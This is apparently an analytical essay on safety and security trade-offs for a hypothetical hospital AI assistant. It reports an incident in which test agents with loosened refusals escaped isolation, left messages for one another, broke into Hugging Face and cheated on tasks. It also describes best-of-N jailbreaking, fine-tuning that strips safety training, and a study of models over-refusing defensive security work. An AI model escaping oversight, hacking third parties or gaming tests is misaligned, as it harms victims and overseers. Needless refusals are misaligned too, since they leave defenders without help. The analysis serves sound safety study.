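The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the opposite case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure the most they could do, and had placed them in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get solutions to the test.

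No human told the models to break in. An attacker usually needs skill and a motive. The models already had the skill, which OpenAI was measuring, and the test gave them the motive. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents (models working on tasks by themselves) rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident, 93 per cent came from those 198. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it. It didn't, so the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI adds that training had rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

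The losses fell mostly on others:

- Hugging Face lost control of some internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.
- Its users had to consider replacing their own access tokens, which the company recommended as a precaution.
- The holders of four accounts on four other services had strangers' software in their accounts. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the other two.
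- Some private test data ended up in a public dataset.

OpenAI also had intruders in its own research systems and delayed some training, but it says that its customers' data were unaffected.

Hugging Face recognised that AI agents were carrying out the attack, but not that they had escaped from another company's test. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI came forward, the company wrote that it could not identify the attacker's model. (Its investigators had to use a model on their own machines because the commercial ones refused their requests.) The incident was a security failure for Hugging Face and a malfunction for OpenAI, whose models had done something the company never intended. It also fits Lin and colleagues' account of an attack, if software can be an adversary with a goal.

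OpenAI could have connected the two sides earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service, and the company opened a security incident the next day. The leaders who handled it did not know what the messages implied. They repaired the service, the tests resumed, and the agents were inside Hugging Face within a week. If the people who knew about the agents' odd behaviour and the people repairing the service had shared what they knew, the tests might have stayed off, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

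Hugging Face's security depended on OpenAI's safety, but neither company had the other's list. The hospital is in a better position because it has both lists and can compare them. It should include the assistant itself among the attackers in its security goals. An assistant with a target such as "no unanswered messages by six o'clock" and more access than it needs could close messages or open records even if no outsider told it to.

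### What the joint methods find and miss

Engineers have developed methods for analyzing accidents and attacks together. Two of these, STPA-Sec and STPA-SafeSec, extend STPA, the method the hospital used to list unsafe commands. Analysts using them also consider whether an attacker could have inserted a command. Kolb and colleagues apply this approach to the door and find that a person could turn the lock while the door is open, which would keep it from shutting and let anyone enter even though every part works. The approach is good at finding such problems, and it could have found the Hugging Face chain if the analysts had included outside computers in their diagram. It may reveal conflicts between safety and security, but it has no notation for recording them and requires manual work by experts.

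SAHARA (security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment) comes from the car industry. Engineers list the ways an attacker could interfere with each part of the car, such as forging or altering a message, and grade each threat by the knowledge and equipment it takes and the damage it could do. Threats that could violate a safety goal go into the hazard analysis that ISO 26262 requires. The method identifies attacks that lead to injury, but it is much less useful for breaches that injure nobody, and it does not identify measures that conflict with each other. Kolb and colleagues mention SAHARA but leave it out of their comparison because it uses text instead of formal models.

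Hänninen and colleagues tested a similar idea on vehicles that carry material in an underground mine, some of which an operator above ground can drive remotely while dangerous gases remain after blasting. They first analysed the hazards under a machinery safety standard, then extended the analysis to people who misuse the system on purpose or by accident. They report that they "quite easily" found hazards the first analysis had missed, and could grade and treat them under the same standard. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because they tested their own method on one system still in development and do not say how many new hazards they found.

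Combined fault and attack trees are the most common approach. A fault tree starts with the event to prevent and works down through its causes. For example, people are trapped if there is a fire AND the door is locked. An attack tree does the same for an attacker's goal. The two trees treat alternatives differently. Suppose a lock can fail in either of two independent ways, each with a 10 per cent chance. A fault tree gives the chance of at least one failure, 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 19 per cent. An attack tree gives 10 per cent, because it assumes that the attacker picks the best route. That is too low if the attacker can try both, so anyone who combines the trees has to choose one rule and state it.

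The simplest combination takes each basic failure in the fault tree and adds an attack tree showing how someone could cause it. For the hospital, "the alert disappears" would get a branch for the forged letter. This describes the ransom case well, but it only allows attacks to cause failures, so it can't express the Hugging Face case, in which a malfunction led to the breach. It also can't represent the fire door's antagonism without an added symbol for "not". Another kind merges the two trees freely, so it can show causes in both directions, but it doesn't distinguish failures from attacks and so can't be used to study the trade-off between them. Attack-fault trees add the order of events and the attacker's skills and budget, so they can be used to find the most likely attack at a given cost.

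Kolb and colleagues compared 14 formal methods published up to 2020. Seven of them combine fault and attack trees, and only five can express all four relations. None of the 14 introduced a new way to describe or measure how safety and security affect each other. The largest tree in the case studies had 24 junctions, which might be enough to model a small assistant but not a hospital. The survey is five years old, so newer methods may do better.

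Nigam and colleagues calculate how leaving out security weakens a safety argument. They describe the state of the argument with three values that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Suppose these are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If nobody has assessed security and it matters a good deal (a weight of 2), they divide belief and disbelief by 3 and add the amount removed to uncertainty. Belief falls to 0.23 and uncertainty rises to 0.70. If an assessment finds the security risk acceptable, belief rises to 0.90 instead. The formula is only an illustration and the weight is a matter of judgement, but it is sensible for belief to fall without a security assessment and rise after a favourable one. A safety report on the hospital's alerts deserves little confidence if its writers never asked who could switch them off.

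### Safety in vulnerability scores

Software makers and public databases often score software flaws from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Hospitals and other users rely on the scores to decide what to repair first. FIRST, a non-profit organisation, owns the system and released version 4 on 1 November 2023, according to *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*, a page of the American government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Version 4 has two entries for injuries to people.

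The first is an optional note from whoever scores the flaw. CERT/CC's *Safety* defines it as "present" if the consequences would be at least "marginal" (serious injury) in the safety standard IEC 61508, and "negligible" if they would be minor injuries at worst. Under the version 4 specification of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, such notes do not change the score.

Users of CVSS v4 may adjust a flaw's score to fit their own environment. One value they can choose is "Safety", which ranks above "high" and applies to flaws whose exploitation could predictably injure someone. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* lists this value.

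Suppose a flaw lets an outsider freeze a hospital's nurse alert screen. The firm that makes the screen software also sells it to hotels for room-service orders, so it gives the flaw a middling score and leaves the "Safety" value blank. FIRST warns, in a passage reproduced in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, that a blank does not mean nobody can get hurt. The hospital has to set the value itself, or it will fix this flaw after others that could only expose the canteen menu.

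The "Safety" value is available for damage to integrity and availability but not for a loss of confidentiality. A flaw that reveals a woman's address to a violent former partner could receive the optional note, but the hospital could not raise its score by marking it "Safety". CVSS also scores only vulnerabilities. The separated husband needed none because he used his wife's old permission, and the agents' readiness to cheat would have had no score before they escaped.

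### The hospital's lists side by side

Before comparing the goals with each other, the hospital should check them against its six losses. Two losses have no adequate goal. Neither list covers a wrong dose caused by a change to the record, so the hospital adds a security goal that nobody can change a record through the assistant. The lists also don't stop the separated husband from learning where the patient will be, because the confidentiality goal covers people reading other patients' records without permission. The hospital therefore adds a safety goal that only people whose permission the patient has confirmed in the past six months (an illustrative period) can learn where she will be.

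The table below counts both conditional dependence and reinforcement as "supporting". Some answers depend on the measure the hospital chooses, and those entries name the measure. For example, limiting each patient to five messages a day would help during a flood of junk, but it would also block a sixth message from a patient whose pain is getting worse. The two teams would benefit from filling in the table separately, then starting their meeting with the entries on which they disagree.

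| Security goal | Emergency and overdose messages reach a nurse in time | Answers about lethal doses stay within their limit | Only people with a recently confirmed permission learn where a patient will be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients cannot read each other's records | Conflicting: an account lock keeps out a patient with chest pain | Independent, if separate programs enforce them | Supporting: the records show addresses and appointments |
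| No text can withdraw or delay another patient's alert | Supporting: the safety goal fails without it | Independent | Independent |
| Emergency messages get through a flood of junk | Supporting, but conflicting if the hospital limits messages per patient | Independent | Independent |
| No single employee of the software firm can change the hidden instructions | Supporting, but conflicting when an urgent correction has to wait for approval | Supporting: nobody can quietly delete the rule on doses | Independent, if the calendar software checks permissions |
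| A user who tries for a full day cannot get a lethal dose explained | Conflicting, if a refusal closes the message before a nurse reads it | Supporting: one safeguard can serve both | Independent |
| Nobody can change a record through the assistant | Independent | Independent | Supporting: nobody can add himself to the people with permission |

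## Confidentiality and the need to detect harm

The hospital's table compares only the hospital's own goals, so it leaves out a conflict with the model's developer. The developer wants to keep conversations for a while to catch people who misuse the model. The hospital wants as few people as possible to hold what its patients write.

### Misuse that no single message shows

If the safeguard on lethal doses fails on one wording in a hundred (an illustrative rate), a user who sends 300 versions of the question has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance that at least one works. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists this technique, best-of-N jailbreaking, among the reasons for storing conversations. A filter that judges each message and then discards it cannot connect the 300 attempts, but a program that can review the day's messages can detect that one person asked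 the same question 300 times.

Other attackers divide a job into parts that look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that stolen logins are also hard to spot because each of the thief's requests looks ordinary. Attacks can also be largely automated. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from session to session.

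The hospital could face a small version of this. On Monday, a man looking for his former partner uses his own account to ask which days the antenatal clinic runs. On Wednesday, he uses his mother's account to ask which entrance its patients use. Neither answer reveals a patient's record, but together they could help him find her.

To detect harm spread across several messages and accounts, a program needs the earlier messages when the later ones arrive, and some way to tell which accounts belong together. How long the messages must be kept depends on how long the attacker waits between them. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic did not argue for 30 days in particular. If an attacker waits six weeks between questions, a 30-day store will have deleted the first before the second arrives.

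### The retention dispute of 2026

Many companies buy access to models under zero data retention agreements, in which the provider stores neither the request nor the answer. The provider can still check each exchange as it happens, and Anthropic keeps the results of those checks even for these customers.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended this arrangement for its strongest models, sold under the names Mythos and Fable, and began keeping every prompt and response for 30 days. By default its staff could not read them, but a small group of approved reviewers could open conversations flagged by automated systems, and a log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each time they did so. Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. Nothing changed for ordinary consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Engadget's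 *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that the company also said it would not apply the rule to the latest version of Opus, another of its models.

For the invented hospital, the rule would have kept 300,000 patient messages and the assistant's replies on another company's servers at any given time. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This overstates the law. The regulation lets a company store personal data for a stated purpose if it has a proper legal basis, and Anthropic offers American healthcare customers an arrangement that allows storage under extra safeguards. The everyday obstacle was paperwork. Anthropic's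 *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers who entrust their data to an additional company have to notify their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing.

In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for catching attacks that span many requests. On 19 August OpenAI declined to follow. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep zero retention for eligible business customers and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Under this system, conversations stay on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search related conversations for patterns, and OpenAI's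 staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The one exception is flagged images, which OpenAI keeps for people to review even under zero retention because the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

In September Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, an early release followed on 23 November. Conversations were still kept for 30 days, but customers could now store them in their own cloud.

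| | Ordinary zero retention | Anthropic's rule of June | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Nobody | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google for customers who buy through their own services | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Nobody needs any | The company that stores the data, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
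| What the software scans | Each exchange by itself | Many exchanges together | Related exchanges together | Stored exchanges together, in occasional 15-minute scans |
| Who gets the alert | The provider | Anthropic | The customer in full, OpenAI as a category and severity | The customer in detail, Anthropic without the conversation |
| Whether the provider's staff can read the text | No | Yes, if the systems flag it | No, apart from the images described above | No |

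The last column assumes that the customer has turned on customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review. These are separate options, so a hospital that chose only the storage might still be allowing Anthropic's staff to review flagged conversations. The hospital would also lose some functions. For example, Anthropic's system refuses new batch jobs under these safeguards, so the hospital couldn't use them to draft routine replies overnight.

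In this arrangement, the customer is whoever has the account with the developer or the cloud company. For the hospital's assistant, that may be the software firm, which would then hold the keys and receive the alerts. The hospital should settle this in the contract. The contract should also exclude the two-year retention period, because Anthropic's documentation still allows the company to keep flagged conversations that long for customers with zero retention.

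### What detection loses

If each customer's conversations are stored separately under a separate key, software that scans one store can't easily compare its text with another's. A thief with stolen logins from five customers could split his questions among them. Anthropic would receive any alerts from the five scans, but there would be none if each set of questions looked innocent. The company says it needs to correlate data across time and accounts, but that doesn't necessarily mean across customers.

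The alert also warns the fraudsters if they are themselves the customer. Anthropic gets an alert too and could presumably close the account, but it would have to act without reading what they wrote. When the customer is honest, its own staff have to investigate. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't train its detectors on the conversations, so any improvement has to come from other data.

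Anthropic called retention essential in August, but from September until the new system was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention because they would not accept the rule. This exception is awkward for Anthropic's argument. The customers may have been low-risk banks and hospitals, which would make the exception reasonable but would also mean the rule was wider than it needed to be.

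The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* points out that OpenAI gave few details on how it would handle false positives. A customer contesting a decision can share the conversation with OpenAI, so an innocent customer may have to give up some confidentiality to clear its name.

For the hospital, the new arrangement is still better than the June rule. The hospital has to keep patients' messages anyway, and its nurses already have a right to read them. A second copy at the developer would give criminals another place to break into and courts another place to search. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never held their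 data. Nobody has established whether a court could obtain logs from a customer's own storage in a suit against the AI company.

### Hiding the text from the provider's own machines

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that a promise that employees can't read the data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't, because software must decrypt a conversation to scan it. The model also has to process the decrypted prompt, so even under ordinary zero retention the text is briefly exposed on the provider's machines.

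Private inference aims to close that gap. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI has begun a closed test with a small group of companies, and compares the approach to the one Apple uses for Siri requests in the cloud. The technique underneath, confidential computing, works roughly like this:

1. The processor encrypts part of its memory, so that neither the owner of the machine nor its operating system can read what is inside.
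2. It produces a fingerprint of the program running there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program the customer trusts.
4. If they match, the customer sends the prompt in a form that only the sealed part of the machine can decrypt. The model's answer comes back the same way.

The safety check can also run inside the sealed part and send out only a label. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 conference talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues along these lines that the supposed trade-off between catching misuse and protecting users partly results from poor infrastructure. An engineer can then limit how much information leaks. With 20 categories and four grades of severity (illustrative numbers), each alert can take only 80 values, or a little over six bits. The developer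 would still learn something about a patient at this hospital from an alert in the category "suicide".

The fingerprint shows which program is running, but a program that forwards every conversation mentioning a pregnancy would also have a valid fingerprint, so customers need somebody to inspect the detector. Developers have a reason to refuse, since an attacker who knows exactly what the detector looks for can evade it. An outside auditor could read the code in confidence and vouch for its fingerprint, but as of early September neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its new system. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users still have to trust the processor's maker and the abuse monitoring, so the protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

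### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a public chatbot has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning serious harm. A detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. (All the figures are illustrative, and the detector is probably better than a real one.)

The detector finds 100 × 0.9 = 90 of the culprits. It also flags 9,999,900 × 0.001, or about 10,000, innocent people. Only 90 of the 10,090 flagged accounts, or 0.9 per cent, belong to culprits. Although the detector correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people, nearly all its accusations are wrong because innocent people are so much more common than culprits.

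| Method | Culprits flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every account | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Add a second, independent check that keeps 90% of the culprits and 1% of the innocent | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Scan only the 50,000 accounts with the most refused requests, which include 80 culprits | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| The same, but innocent people in this group set off the detector ten times as often | 72 | 499 | 13% |

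The second row is optimistic because the two checks, like the hospital's two models, will probably share some mistakes, such as flagging the same crime novelist. The last row is more realistic than the one above it because people whose requests the model often refuses tend to write about the things detectors look for.

If people do the second check, users lose some confidentiality. To clear 10,000 innocent users by reading 20 conversations from each, reviewers would read 200,000 private conversations. They would open 112 accounts for each culprit they found, and at 15 minutes per account, clearing the innocent users would take about 2,500 hours. These users also differ from a random sample. They include a nurse asking about overdoses, a woman asking how a violent husband might track her phone, and a teenager describing a fantasy of revenge that he will never act on. Their conversations are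 among the most private the company holds.

A provider can say that no breach of confidentiality has occurred, because its terms of service make the reviewers authorised readers. That meets the definition but is unlikely to satisfy the woman. The hospital's or provider's goals should include a separate limit on how many innocent people have their conversations read by a stranger, alongside the number of culprits it hopes to catch.

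Encryption moves the job of reviewing requests to the customer's staff, who may be better placed to do it, but it doesn't change these calculations. Unlike a public chatbot's reviewers, who usually have nobody to phone, a bank's security team can phone the employee whose login has started sending strange requests at night.

### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. In June 2025 OpenAI had flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to the attacker and closed it over content about violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which was a credible and imminent plan to hurt people.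 It contacted the police after the shooting.

Later that month OpenAI described its changes in a letter to the Canadian government. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company would consider a report. OpenAI said it would have reported the attacker's first account under the new rules. It also said it would set up a direct contact with Canadian police and look harder for banned users who return, because the attacker had opened a second account that the company found only afterwards.

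It is uncertain whether a report would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the family's home over mental-health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. The old threshold is also hard to judge without knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who hurt nobody. The decision looks bad if there were two such accounts, but if there were 2,000, reporting them all would have sent officers to 2,000 homes, including those of people in a mental crisis, for whom an armed visit can end in injury.

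People also tell chatbots things they would not tell a person, and some of them are looking for a reason not to act. If they expect to be reported, they may stop writing, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can steer them to help. OpenAI gave weight to this concern in August 2025, when it said it would not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Supporters of reporting usually reply that people still confide in doctors and therapists, whose duty of confidence gives way when a patient seriously threatens someone. That comparison supports having an exception, but a therapist knows the patient and answers to a professional body, while a reviewer at an AI company has only the text.

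A defensible rule would have a trained person read the whole conversation before any report, require signs of a real intention to hurt someone but not a complete plan, and pass on only what the police need. The provider should publish how many reports it makes and, as far as the police will tell it, how many turned out to be mistaken. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a lower threshold is saving lives or mostly frightening harmless people, such as novelists.

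If the account in the Tumbler Ridge case was an ordinary consumer one, the new zero-retention systems would have made no difference, because OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover its free and paid consumer plans, according to Axios. For business customers, a developer that receives only a category and a severity has almost nothing to tell the police, so the customer has to decide whether to report. The hospital is fairly well prepared for this, because its clinicians already have rules on breaking confidence to protect others. It still needs to write down who applies those rules to messages that arrive overnight.

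### Outside testers and developers' secrets

Developers also have information to protect, chiefly the model weights. Customers and governments want outsiders to test the models, because developers benefit from good results. Giving testers more access lets them find more problems but also increases how much could leak.

| Form of access | What it can reveal | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
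| The public product | Dangerous answers that get past the safeguards, and everyday errors such as missed emergencies | Very little |
| A version without refusals or filters | What the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards | Misuse of that version, which the developer can watch and cut off |
| Further training on the developer's own servers | How easily a little training removes the safeguards, and abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out | Some knowledge of how the model responds to training |
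| The weights themselves | Stronger attacks, calculated from the model's internal numbers, and possibly hidden triggers | Theft of the model |
| Documents and interviews with staff | Problems that the developer already knew about, and weak points in its own tests | Trade secrets |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can only send questions and read answers will miss too much. Their case is strongest for rare faults. The phrase that withdraws alerts in the hospital's assistant might never turn up in thousands of test messages. A tester who can calculate which inputs change the model's behaviour has a better chance of finding it, but finding it is still far from certain because researchers understand only part of what a large model's internal numbers do.

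Access to a model's weights doesn't replace access to the developer's staff. For example, nobody could have learned from the weights about the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in. After Claude models gained access to real computer systems without authorisation, Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Reviewers of such an incident need the logs, which may contain the victims' data as well as the developer's.

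The developer's worry is also reasonable. If ten outside groups each held a copy of the weights, and each had an illustrative 1 per cent chance of losing it in a year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be nearly 10 per cent. An organisation that tests models well may still fall far short of the protection required by RAND's higher security levels.

Much of the conflict disappears if the developer keeps the model on a sealed machine, the tester sends in code to examine it, and only the results come out. The developer can also limit how much data leaves each day. If the weights take up a terabyte and the tester may remove 10 megabytes a day, copying them would take about 270 years. The same confidential computing that protects customers' prompts could protect the tester's methods from the developer, who could not read the code while it ran.

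Testers also need confidentiality. The ARC Prize Foundation, which measures reasoning with private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 when the 30-day rule came in. Anthropic would have stored the questions, and correct answers from a model that has already seen them don't show that it can reason. The public therefore lost an independent measurement of the model because of a rule meant to make it safer.

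The hospital can answer most of its own questions with the least sensitive kind of access. For example, it can check whether the model misses heart attacks by sending it messages. It depends on others to test for hidden triggers and dangerous abilities, and "independently tested" on a sales page could mean only that someone spent an afternoon with the public product. The hospital should therefore ask the developer which outsiders tested the model, which version they tested, what access they had and how long they tested it.

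### Publishing the weights

A developer can also give up secrecy by publishing the weights for anyone to download. This would solve the hospital's retention problem, because the hospital could run the model on its own machines. No message would leave the building, and no developer could require 30-day retention. The hospital would also keep the assistant if its supplier went bankrupt. But it would have to secure and maintain the machines itself, which a large hospital may do well and a small one badly.

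Publishing a model's weights also settles the argument over outside testing, because any university can examine them. It helps defenders in an emergency too, as it helped Hugging Face's investigators.

When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer loses every safeguard that depends on its servers. It can't scan conversations, close accounts or recall a dangerous version. The safeguards inside the model are easy to remove. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through the company's own training service. OpenAI could respond by screening the examples that customers submit, but it could not do the same for a model that people had downloaded.

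How much this matters depends on what the model adds to what criminals already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics should compare an open model with closed models and ordinary web searches, and that most studies of misuse had not done so. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. Both conclusions were based on the models available at the time. Models that can break into a real company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, change the comparison for cyberattacks, but not for a small model that sorts hospital messages.

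A single rule for all models will therefore be wrong for some of them. A developer should use the second and third kinds of access in the table to estimate what a version without safeguards would let a malicious person do that they could not do already. If it would add very little, secrecy mainly protects the developer's income, and customers with confidential data gain a good deal from openness. If it would seriously help with a mass attack, the developer should keep the weights private. Wrongly withholding a model is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because a developer can publish the weights later but can never take them back once they are public.

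## Refusing dangerous requests and helping defenders

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can control what the model answers. But a request often doesn't show whether the person making it is dangerous, especially in computer security.

Suppose a technician at the hospital finds an unfamiliar program on the server that carries the nurses' alerts. She deletes it, but it comes back after every restart, so she pastes part of its code into a chatbot and asks how it survives. A criminal who writes such programs could ask the same question in the same words to learn how to make his own survive. If the chatbot answers both of them, it helps the criminal. Refusing both would slow him down a little, but it would also leave the alerts exposed while the technician works out the answer by hand.

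Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, lists other defensive jobs that look like attacks. Defenders study exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to judge how far the damage could spread. They scan their own networks for weak points and take apart an attacker's tools so they can recognise them next time.

Developers train models to refuse such requests as a safety measure. A model makes a false refusal when it refuses a legitimate request like the technician's. This refusal works against the hospital's security goal that nobody can withdraw another patient's alert, and so against the patients the alerts protect.

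### A study of 2,390 requests

Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, measured how often this happens in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026). Their 2,390 requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each conversation was one request and one reply, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3.3. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't help" and counted any match as a refusal.

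The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 per cent. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent. The rate was highest for system hardening (removing unnecessary ways into a system), at 43.8 per cent, followed by malware analysis at 34.3, vulnerability assessment at 22.7 and incident response at 18.9. The models refused no requests about analysing logs, a task that involves few attack-related terms.

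The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained one of 11 attack-like words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2 per cent of other requests. They also refused students more often when the students stated their authority, for example by writing that they were on the blue team (the defending side), at 21.8 per cent against 11.6 per cent. The models refused half of the requests that had both an attack-like word and a claim of authority.

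Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations for the effect of stating authority. The justification may make the request look sensitive, or the models may have learned to associate it with jailbreaks, because people who attempt them often claim to be security researchers. A claim of authority should carry little weight, since anyone can type one, but it should count against a student only if attackers make such claims more often than defenders do.

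The researchers also rewrote the requests to remove the claims of authority, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Some of that drop could be chance, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and the paper does not report rerunning the original requests.

The finding about attack-like words is weaker than it looks. Based on the published percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the 11 words, and about 255 of the 291 refusals were of requests that contained none. Only about ten requests had both an attack-like word and a claim of authority, so the 50 per cent figure rests on about five refusals. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests without attack-like words as equivalent in meaning to those with them, but these counts suggest that this group is all the other requests, including the easy ones about logs.

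In another test that fits this reading, they trained simple classifiers to predict refusals. A classifier given only information on whether a request contained the words and the claims of authority ranked a refused request above an answered one about 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A classifier given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning did so 83 per cent of the time. The models were therefore probably reacting more to a request's subject than to its vocabulary. If so, a defender who avoids the word "exploit" will still get many refusals.

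The measurement of refusals was also rough. Three of the researchers read 200 replies, half of which the program had marked as refusals, and judged only 35 per cent of the 200 to be refusals. For that reason they call their published rates upper bounds, but the rates may be nearly right. The agreement figures imply that the program wrongly marked 35 of the 100 replies it flagged and missed 5 refusals among the other 100. Applied to all 2,390 requests, that makes about 100 replies wrongly counted as refusals and about 100 refusals missed. These errors could roughly cancel in the total, even though many of the individual labels are wrong.

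Not every request was clearly defensive. In the paper's example of a rewritten request, a student who wants to train competitors asks for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. That may be legitimate, but a cautious person might ask a question or two before helping.

The largest limitation is that all three models date from 2024. Their makers have since released several generations of successors, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models that defenders use now. Defenders were still complaining about refusals in August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

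Campbell and colleagues expect false refusals to do more damage when software agents work alone. A student who is refused can rephrase the question or read the manual instead. An agent removing malware from the hospital's server overnight might meet a refusal halfway through, leave the server exposed and still report the job as done. This is a prediction, since they did not test any agents, but the hospital could easily catch such failures by having the agent log each refusal and alert a person.

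### What happened to Hugging Face's investigators

Investigators at Hugging Face met this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into the company's systems. They wanted to use language models to reconstruct the order of events from a log of more than 17,000 entries, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This required submitting large amounts of the attacker's commands and code. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests.

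The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials it contained left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident. It added that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

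Others took it as that argument. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let his team work without asking anyone's permission. Delangue's company hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest in them, but that doesn't make his account of the refusals less believable.

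The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct a defender, but Sacks's conclusion goes further than the incident supports. The intruders were themselves models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for a test, so the incident is also a warning about capable models with fewer restrictions.

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, thinks most organisations could not have done what Hugging Face did. Running open models is Hugging Face's business, yet Bianco writes that the switch still delayed its response. He recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready. This is good advice for the hospital, which could test both its usual model and its fallback on an old piece of malware every few months. An untested fallback may turn out to be too slow on the hospital's machines or too weak for the job.

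### When a refusal does less damage than an answer

Whether to refuse can be treated as a calculation. Let p be the chance that the person asking is malicious, A the cost of helping an attacker, and D the cost of refusing a defender. Answering costs p × A on average, because it does damage only when the asker is an attacker. Refusing costs (1 − p) × D, because it does damage only when the asker is a defender. Refusing is therefore better when

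pA > (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > D/(A + D).

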